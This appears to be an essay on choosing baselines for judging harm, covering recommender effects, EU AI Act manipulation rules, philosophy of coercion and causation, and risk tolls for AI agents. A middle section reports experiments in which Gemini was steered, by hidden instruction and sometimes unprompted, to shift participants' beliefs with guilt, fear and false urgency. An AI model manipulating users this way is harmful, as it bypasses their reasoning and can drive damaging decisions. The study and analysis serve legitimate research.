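Random recommendations are only one version of a world without the recommender. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues listed others: showing the newest posts first, using a competitor's recommender, or having no platform at all. Suppose a user's interest in extreme posts starts at 3 on a scale of 10 and reaches 5 after a year with a recommender. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

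| Baseline | User's interest in the baseline | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 3 | +2 |
| Random posts | 6 | −1 |
| Newest posts first | 5 | 0 |
| Competitor's recommender | 7 | −2 |
| No platform | 2 | +3 |

The recommender makes the user more extreme, less extreme or neither, depending on what the user would see without it. Random posts are a poor baseline because they reflect whatever is on the platform. If a company paid its contributors to write rants, that baseline would become more extreme, and the company's recommender would look more moderate without having changed.

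Natural change can also be bad. If users would have become more polarised without the recommender, a penalty for departing from their natural preferences discourages the recommender from preventing that polarisation. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing such a baseline seems like a technical decision but involves a political judgement.

They suggest asking users instead, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Users answer before the month starts, so what the recommender does during that month can't have shaped their answer. They also suggest asking users afterwards whether they approve of how they changed, but a recommender that had changed someone's values might also have caused them to approve of the change. Companies may also have a financial reason to ignore the answers.

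### Conversations compared with one-sided cards

Experiments can compare groups of people instead of simulating one person twice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic in one of three ways, and gave their view again.

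- With explicit steering, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them toward one side and to use specific manipulative techniques.
- With non-explicit steering, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
- In the control group, participants turned over cards with short written arguments and did not talk to a model.

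The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the participant began on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint. They counted it as strengthened if the participant began on the same side, or at the midpoint, and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Topic and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
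|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

Both versions of the model persuaded more people than the cards did on policy and finance. On health, the explicitly steered version flipped more beliefs than the cards did, while the other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive on those topics.

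Actions changed less than beliefs. About 40% of participants in the two policy conversations agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% after the cards. In the finance experiments, 62% and 60% of participants in the two conversations invested a bonus payment, compared with 52% after the cards. The other four tests of behaviour, such as donating money or paying for a trial of a supplement, showed no clear difference.

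The cards were one-sided too. In the policy experiments, all six cards argued for the same side, and in the others, three praised one option and three criticised its rival. The comparison therefore measures how much more a one-sided conversation persuades people than one-sided text does. It leaves out any persuasion the two have in common, and it can't separate the effect of the model's manipulative techniques from the other advantages of a conversation, such as answering a participant's own objections.

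With a balanced set of cards, the study would have measured the effect of a one-sided conversation compared with fair information. A group that answered twice without receiving any information would have shown how many people change their answers anyway. If 20% of the health participants in such a group had flipped, the non-explicitly steered model's rate of 41% would have been about twice the no-information rate, although slightly lower than the rate for the cards.

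Comparing the model with the cards also changes which topic looks most dangerous. Under explicit steering, the share of participants whose beliefs grew stronger was highest for health, then policy, then finance. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the model by the odds with the cards, and these reverse the order: 4.76 for finance, 1.46 for policy and 1.04 for health. The cards strengthened 58% of beliefs about health, where they were reviews by other users, but only 17% in finance. The researchers acknowledge that stronger cards may partly explain the model's weak results on health. The raw percentages don't rank the topics fairly either, because the questions differed.

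A better control for manipulation would be a conversation with no hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues ran such conversations, instructing the model to help the participant decide, but only with simulated participants. At least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, appeared in 1.9% of responses in these neutral conversations, 22.3% with non-explicit steering and 64.5% with explicit steering. Running the neutral version with real people would show how much the hidden goal changes their beliefs, apart from any effect of talking to a model.

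Other recent persuasion experiments use different baselines. The 2026 study of conspiracy theories used participants' earlier beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) that compared models with human persuaders, including political consultants and people paid to persuade. That work found that models can do better than human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personalising a model's arguments added little.

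The right comparison depends on the question. A campaign deciding whether to replace its staff with a model needs to compare the model with human persuaders. But a model could be less persuasive than a political consultant and still change many people's minds, so a regulator worried about the total effect needs a comparison with people nobody tried to persuade.

### A decision they would not otherwise have taken

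European law already includes a counterfactual test. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the system.
2. The system uses at least one of these techniques.
3. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to one "that they would not have otherwise taken".
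4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's official guidance on the test, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, describes what people would otherwise have done in three ways: what they would have decided without the manipulative techniques, without any exposure to the AI system, or with full awareness of the influences on them. These three descriptions can give different answers, for example when a chatbot persuades a woman to take a ruinous loan with several accurate arguments and a false claim that the offer ends tonight.

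| Comparison | What she would have done | Did her decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation without the false deadline | Taken the loan | No |
| No conversation | Not taken it | Yes |
| The same conversation, knowing that the deadline was a trick | Refused out of distrust | Yes |

The first comparison fits the wording of Article 5 best, because the Act requires the technique itself, not just the conversation, to cause the decision. The second would count the effect of the accurate arguments as part of the distortion. The third tests whether she would have objected to the trick, not whether it worked.

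Google DeepMind's comparison with cards comes closer to the second, since it removes the whole conversation. The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering comes closer to the first. There, the instruction to manipulate made no clear difference to beliefs about policy, but it raised the share of flipped beliefs about health from 41% to 55%. The model sometimes used manipulative cues without the instruction, so even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of manipulation.

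Following consumer law, the European Commission considers it enough that a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" member of the group it affects, so regulators don't have to prove what any particular person would have done. In consumer law, the average person is reasonably well informed and observant, and courts decide how that person would typically react by judgement instead of statistics. Regulators can apply this test without evidence of what people would have done uninfluenced, but it replaces a prediction about real people with a partly idealised standard. When a system tailors its influence to each user, regulators may look at individuals instead. The choice of group also matters. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, results in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

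*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised a draft of the article for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants long before the change affects their behaviour. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The Commission's guidance extends this to how people form opinions and beliefs, and covers harm that takes time to appear. But a recommender that slowly changed its users' politics would be hard to ban unless someone could link the change to a harmful decision.

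The guidance is not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports on an EU plan to also prohibit ten manipulative designs. A blacklist normally lets a regulator act on the design alone, without asking what users would have done otherwise.

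### Manipulation as a way of influencing people

Many philosophers define manipulation by how a person is influenced, not by the result. Akbulut and colleagues take this view, defining manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence that the person can examine. They say manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. It does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the change is against the person's interests.

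Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give a reason to care about how preferences form even when the resulting preferences are good. People also have preferences about that process. Someone whose tastes come from subliminal messages can't correctly understand why they have those tastes, even if they would have chosen them for themselves.

A process account and a comparison with an uninfluenced person can disagree in either direction. Suppose a chatbot uses guilt to get a donation from a user who had already decided to give the same amount. The user makes the same decision they would have made without the chatbot, but the chatbot still tried to manipulate them. A good mathematics tutor, by contrast, changes a student's beliefs a great deal without manipulating them.

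Article 5 requires both a manipulative process and a harmful result, so it doesn't cover either case. The European Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot lawful under Article 5 because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Under a strict process account, the chatbot would still be objectionable if users didn't know about the techniques. The Commission accepts subliminal language teaching as non-manipulative if users understand and freely agree to it.

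Google DeepMind's experiments show the same separation between process and result. In the policy conversations with real participants, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The two versions changed beliefs about equally often, so judging the instruction to manipulate only by its effect on beliefs would miss how much worse it made the model's behavior.

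Participants were less likely to move toward the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show that guilt makes people harder to persuade, since the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting. But they do make it unsafe to use a count of these cues to predict how many people a model will sway.

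Process accounts disagree about which processes count as manipulation. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues argued that manipulation probably has to be covert. They reasoned that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin and colleagues cite guilt trips as a counterexample, since these can work on someone who sees what is happening. Guilt trips don't fit well under coercion, because they leave all of the person's options open. The Commission's guidance also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

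A process account still requires a standard, even though it doesn't require a comparison with a world without the system. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear partly as exaggerating a real danger, so identifying one requires knowing how large the danger is. They used a language model to identify the cues, and it matched the experts' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched ordinary raters only 57.3% of the time, and those raters agreed with the experts even less than the model did.

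## Rules proposed for choosing a baseline

Philosophers have argued about baselines for coercion since 1969, when Robert Nozick published his article "Coercion". Coercion usually works through threats, and telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off than the baseline if they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

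The encyclopedia classifies a proposal by comparing the outcome that the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber who will hurt a passer-by for keeping their money is making a threat, because people who keep their money don't normally get hurt. A travel agent who will provide no holiday to a customer who doesn't pay is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays.

### The expected course and the required course

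Nozick considered two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines. They agree in the case of the robber, but Nozick gave two examples where they don't.

In the first case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, for no reason related to the slave's behavior. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. In the second case, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also do something disagreeable.

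| Proposal | If the recipient refuses | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what morality requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to slave | A beating | Offer: the beating would have happened anyway | Threat: nobody should beat or own him |
| Dealer to addict | No dose | Threat: the addict usually gets one for $20 | Offer: the dealer shouldn't supply drugs at all |

Nozick thought both proposals were threats. Neither baseline gives that result in both cases, so he proposed using whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, and the addict prefers the usual sale. Applying this rule requires only a rough knowledge of what the recipient wants.

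This rule's weakness is that it uses preferences only when the two baselines disagree. Michael Gorr objected that if preferences matter then, they should always matter. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can want almost anything. An employee would probably like to be paid for doing nothing, and measured against that baseline, an employer who says that shirkers will lose their jobs is making a coercive threat. Limiting the choice to two baselines avoids this result, but the conclusion then depends largely on a limit that the theorist sets.

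If the baseline were always the normal course of events, choosing it would require only a record of what people have done. Harry Frankfurt objected that a shopkeeper who raises a price would then be threatening the customers, even if they could buy the same thing more cheaply next door. The person making the proposal can also change what is normal. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) takes from Daniel Lyons the case of a dictator who abolishes his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time in exchange for disagreeable work. Once the subjects are used to having no rights, each exchange looks like an offer.

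Nobody can change the moral baseline in this way. Alan Wertheimer, its best-known defender, holds that a proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate their rights. The threat is coercive if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Applying this rule requires knowing what people owe one another. Zimmerman objects that this makes the rule unhelpful for judging whether something is unjust. We can't use it to learn whether low wages are unjust because they are coercive if we must first decide whether they are unjust. Kiener adds that a police officer who says, "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce someone, though the threat is legitimate.

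Zimmerman tried to define coercion without a moral baseline. He accepts that the slave owner makes an offer, but he calls an offer coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different feasible starting point and the person making the offer actively prevents them from having it. Suppose A kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island, and offers him a bad job in A's factory. B, who owns the island's only other factory and had no part in the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Both exploit him, but only A coerces him, because only A keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

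This rule replaces a question about rights with one about who created the recipient's situation. An editor of the journal that published the article tested it with two cases. In the first, P steals the car that Q needs to earn a living and offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable task. In the second, Q had stolen the car from P years earlier, and P takes it back and makes the same offer. The rule treats the cases alike because P prevents Q from having the car in both. They differ only in whether P has a right to the car. Zimmerman was unsure whether the second offer was coercive, but argued that a good theory may override a few intuitions. The objection is serious because many people would not consider it coercive for owners to set conditions on the use of their own cars.

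### What is normal

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that we combine the statistical and moral baselines into one overall sense of what is normal, rather than choosing between them. On their account, when something abnormal happens, we imagine something more normal in its place, and if that would have changed the outcome, we call the abnormal event the cause.

Their main example comes from an earlier experiment by Knobe and Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. She would have had one if either of them had not taken a pen. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people asked whether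 the professor caused the problem gave an average rating of 5.2, and those asked about the assistant gave 2.8.

Hitchcock and Knobe also offer a reason to think in this way. The equations of a causal model include everything that would have changed the result. A student who failed a test would have avoided the grade if they had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. On their account, people use judgements about causes to pick out the changes worth making. It is useful to consider common alternatives because we are likely to meet them again, and alternatives that break no rules because we usually want to bring them about.

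But people in the experiment may just have been saying whom they blamed. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote a story in which breaking a rule does good. An intern needs two signatures to give a patient a drug. The pharmacist checks the stock and signs. The attending doctor also signs, although hospital policy forbids the drug for this condition because of its dangerous side effects. The patient recovers without ill effects. Nobody can be blamed for a recovery, so if blame explained the first result, people should have treated the doctor and the pharmacist alike. They were still more inclined to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than the pharmacist's. The questionnaire had 3,422 respondents, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

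That result weakens the explanation from blame, but it doesn't show that frequency and duty play the same role. *Cause and Norm* deliberately does not separate their roles. *Two types of typicality* (2012) reports that experiments on two kinds of statistical norm contradicted the predictions of the usual view about normality. The paper instead favours a "responsibility view" of how people judge what agents have caused. If that view is right, the part of the theory that depends on rules is better supported than the part that depends on statistics.

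Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, turn the idea into a formal method. They add a ranking of possible worlds, from more to less normal, to a structural causal model. The ranking can separate cases that have identical equations:

- Lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have started the fire, so fire = max(lightning, match).
- An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Either would have kept the victim alive, so survival = max(no poison, antidote).

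Most people say that the lightning was a cause of the fire but that the antidote was not a cause of the survival. The lightning makes a difference only in a world where nobody drops a match, which is more normal than what happened, while the antidote makes a difference only in a world where somebody poisons the coffee, which is less normal. The method can also rank causes, since a factor counts as more of a cause if the world where it makes a difference is more normal.

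It also explains why people who agree on the facts disagree about causes. Suppose a homeowner goes away in hot, dry weather, and the flowers die because it doesn't rain and the neighbour doesn't water them. Either rain or watering would have saved them. People who expect neighbours to help will blame the neighbour, while those who don't will blame the weather.

The obvious objection is that relying on norms makes causation depend on opinions and social customs. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective once someone has chosen the variables, and that only the further judgement about which factor to hold responsible depends on norms. They also deny that any choice of norms is acceptable, since a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm would have to defend that choice, and others could criticise it.

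This is a good defence of using norms to explain human judgement, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a rule. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which norms ought to count and how to resolve conflicts between them. The slave's morning beating is statistically normal but morally abhorrent, so we have to decide which kind of norm matters more before we can rank a day without it. Combining the two kinds of norm can also hide that decision. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if what most people do were what everyone should do. A company that wants its conduct to look normal can try to make it common, much as the slave owner made beatings routine.

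### What the conversation is about

Perhaps there is no correct baseline. In "Harming in Context" (2005), the philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts that to harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would have been under some alternative action, but argues that the conversation determines which alternative is relevant. Two people can therefore give different answers without either being wrong. When two slaves compare this morning's proposal with their usual treatment, one can truly say that the owner has made things better, even though an abolitionist discussing what he does to the people he enslaves can truly say that he harms them.

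This view explains why decades of examples have not produced an agreed rule. Norcross can easily accept it because he is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by how good their results are. He can rank the owner's options without a baseline: freeing the slave is better than sparing him for a day, which is better than beating him.

The problem is much worse for anyone who thinks that harming people is wrong in itself. A duty not to harm would seem to bind the owner in one conversation but not in another, and he could try to escape criticism by changing the subject to yesterday's beating. Avoiding this requires a reason why one conversation should count more than the other, and Norcross says no reason of that kind exists.

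The purpose of a judgement might determine its baseline. Kiener reports that some theorists, including Mitchell Berman, have given up on a single concept of coercion for all purposes. Suppose someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a stranger. The threat may be coercive enough to count as a wrongful interference with you, but it is much too weak to excuse the killing. Whether the threat counts as coercive depends on what the judgement is for, and people can argue about whether a standard suits its use. Similarly, Richens and colleagues let the question determine the default action for judging harm.

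The purpose of a comparison rules out some baselines but doesn't always determine which one to use. Designers of an AI system also have to choose a baseline before anyone has asked a particular question, as they do with harm penalties.

### Averaging, reporting several, and requiring agreement

If no baseline is privileged, one response is to use several at once. Suppose a beating is worth −10 to the slave, the task is worth −2, and avoiding both is worth 0. The expected course of events is worth −10, and the morally required course is worth 0.

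| Slave's choice | Value | Compared with expected course | Compared with required course | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −10 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Do the task | −2 | +8 | −2 | +3 |

**Averaging** the results across baselines gives a single number, as Random Baseline Shapley does for model explanations. It needs a list of baselines, a weight for each, and a scale on which to compare the results. With equal weights, a slave who does the task is 3 better off on average, so by this measure the owner has done him a favour. If the required course gets a weight of w, the result is 8 − 10w, which is positive whenever w is below 0.8. Choosing the weights therefore requires the moral judgement that averaging seemed to avoid.

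Whoever lists the baselines can also change the result without changing how they are weighted. If the owner counts last week's, last month's and last year's treatment as three separate baselines, and all four baselines get equal weight, the average rises from 3 to 5.5.

Averaging makes more sense when the uncertainty is about a fact. If the right baseline is what the owner would otherwise have done, but he beats the slave on only some mornings, we can weight each possibility by its probability and get the expected value of one counterfactual. We can't interpret an average of the expected and morally required courses this way, because we couldn't learn how much weight to give morality from any amount of evidence about the owner's habits.

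**Reporting several baselines** avoids having to choose weights. The table's third and fourth columns do this, and are more informative than the fifth. The analyst needs enough information to compute every comparison, and the reader then chooses between them. This worked well in Li and Subramani's circuit study, where a second type of ablation changed the numbers but supported the same conclusion.

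Reporting a column for each baseline works less well when the columns disagree and somebody has to act. A court has to decide whether a contract signed under pressure is valid, and a training algorithm needs one reward for each action. The analyst also decides which columns to include, which one to put in the summary, and which to leave to an appendix. An owner who reported three versions of the expected course, and nothing else, would seem thorough. A reader can guard against this only by knowing which comparisons are missing.

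**Requiring agreement** means accepting a conclusion only if it holds for every reasonable baseline. The robber's demand counts as a threat under this rule because it leaves his victim worse off than he would be in either the normal or the required course of events. When independent comparisons agree, the conclusion is much harder to dismiss because we don't need to know which comparison is right.

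The rule is less neutral than it looks, however. If u is how well off someone is and b₁, …, bₙ are the baseline values, then

worse off by every baseline ⇔ u < min(b₁, …, bₙ)

worse off by at least one baseline ⇔ u < max(b₁, …, bₙ)

Requiring all the baselines to agree before we call something harmful therefore means comparing it with the worst baseline on the list. For the slave who refuses, the worst baseline is −10, and he ends with −10, so the rule does not count him as worse off. It also does not count the dealer's proposal as harmful, because the proposal is an offer by the moral baseline. Nozick's rule corresponds to the second line if people prefer whatever is better for them. It compares the recipient's outcome with the best baseline on the list, so it classifies both proposals as threats.

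The choice between the two rules depends on which mistake is worse. A court that could imprison the owner might require agreement, to avoid convicting someone on a debatable standard. A designer who wants an AI system to avoid doing harm might treat an outcome as harmful if it is worse than any one baseline, and accept more false alarms. Under either rule, one baseline can decide the result. The accused can avoid a finding of harm under the first rule by adding a very low baseline to the list, and a critic can secure one under the second by adding a very high baseline. Requiring baselines to be "reasonable" is supposed to exclude both, but deciding which ones are reasonable raises the original question of how to choose a baseline.

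### Fixing the baseline in advance

Committing to a baseline before seeing the outcome prevents people from picking whichever one suits them. Asking people what they want before a recommender can influence them has the same advantage. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper by insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen, builds a system around committing to the baseline in advance. The system would insure an AI agent's actions one at a time, charging a toll for each based on how much risk it adds.

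The contract uses two baselines. The first, a null action, determines which actions carry a toll. An action carries one if, compared with the null action, it changes a part of the outside world that the contract lists, such as a bank account or a production database, and the agent can't undo the change by itself quickly and with few resources. The second baseline, a safe default, determines the size of the toll. The contract names a safe default for each action, which is the available action that serves the same intention while committing the agent to as little as possible.

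| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated "paper" trade |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed change without making it |

The toll for action a is

c(a) = ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after the safe default)

where ρ measures risk. Both losses assume that the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards. If the toll is negative, the agent pays nothing, but it gets no refund for having reduced the risk. Chen's standard choice for a single step is ρ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], which gives large losses more weight than an ordinary average does. A higher γ gives them still more.

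Suppose an agent wants to pay a $1,000 invoice that has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If it drafts the payment instead, a manager will catch most frauds, which lowers the chance of losing the money to 1%. With γ = 0.001, the risk is about $82 for paying and $17 for drafting, so the toll is about $65. If the company that runs the agent could choose the default afterwards, it could claim that the agent would otherwise have ignored the invoice and incurred a certain $100 late fee. Paying would then reduce the risk by $18, and the toll would be zero. The contract prevents this by fixing the default for each action before anyone calculates a toll.

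The agent also starts with a risk budget. Before each action, the system computes a cautious upper estimate of the action's toll. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the system allows the action and deducts the estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human. Chen proves that if all the estimates are high enough with probability 1 − δ, then the total toll of the actions taken stays within the starting budget with at least that probability.

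#### What a contract can't fix

An agent might try to avoid tolls by dividing a large payment into small ones. The system deals with this by charging for total exposure E within a defined unit, such as one company's payments in one currency over a month. The toll for adding ΔE is

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where Φ is a function that starts at zero and never falls as exposure grows. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based reward shaping. If Φ(E) = E²/10,000, one payment of $1,000 costs $100 in tolls, and so do ten payments of $100. But if the operator sends $500 through each of two companies, and the contract treats them as separate units, each pays only $25. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover such cases. An operator could also open new sessions, relabel actions, or act through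 another agent. The contract has to block these routes with further rules, for example by combining companies under common control.

The safe default has another loophole when the manager approves every draft without reading it, because drafting a payment is then as risky as making it. A model that correctly predicted the manager's behaviour would give a toll of zero, even if it used the default named in the contract. The default action does not determine how other people respond, so the contract would also need to say how carefully managers must check drafts.

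Chen says the toll is not the only correct measure of an action's risk. It has a definite value only once the parties have agreed on the safe defaults, the policy the agent follows afterwards, the measure of risk, the units of exposure and the set of models used to predict losses. For irreversible actions, he also defines a premium based on the highest toll under any of those models. This resembles flagging an action if it looks harmful against any one of several baselines, except that the default stays the same and only the predictions vary.

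The budget also limits only the risk that an agent adds to its safe defaults. If the defaults are dangerous, losses can be high even when the agent stays within its budget. A null action changes nothing compared with itself, so omissions carry no toll. This leaves the problems with "doing nothing" in side-effect penalties unsolved. Chen does not claim that tolls make agents safer overall, and notes that an agent with no safer substitute for an action may refuse to act.

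If a contract sets the baseline, the operator and the insurer choose it at signing, when neither knows which default will favour it in a particular case. This makes the choice fairer between them. But both can often predict which defaults will generally be cheap, and the people whom the agent might harm have no part in the negotiation. For example, a slave owner and his insurer could agree years in advance that the safe default is the usual beating.
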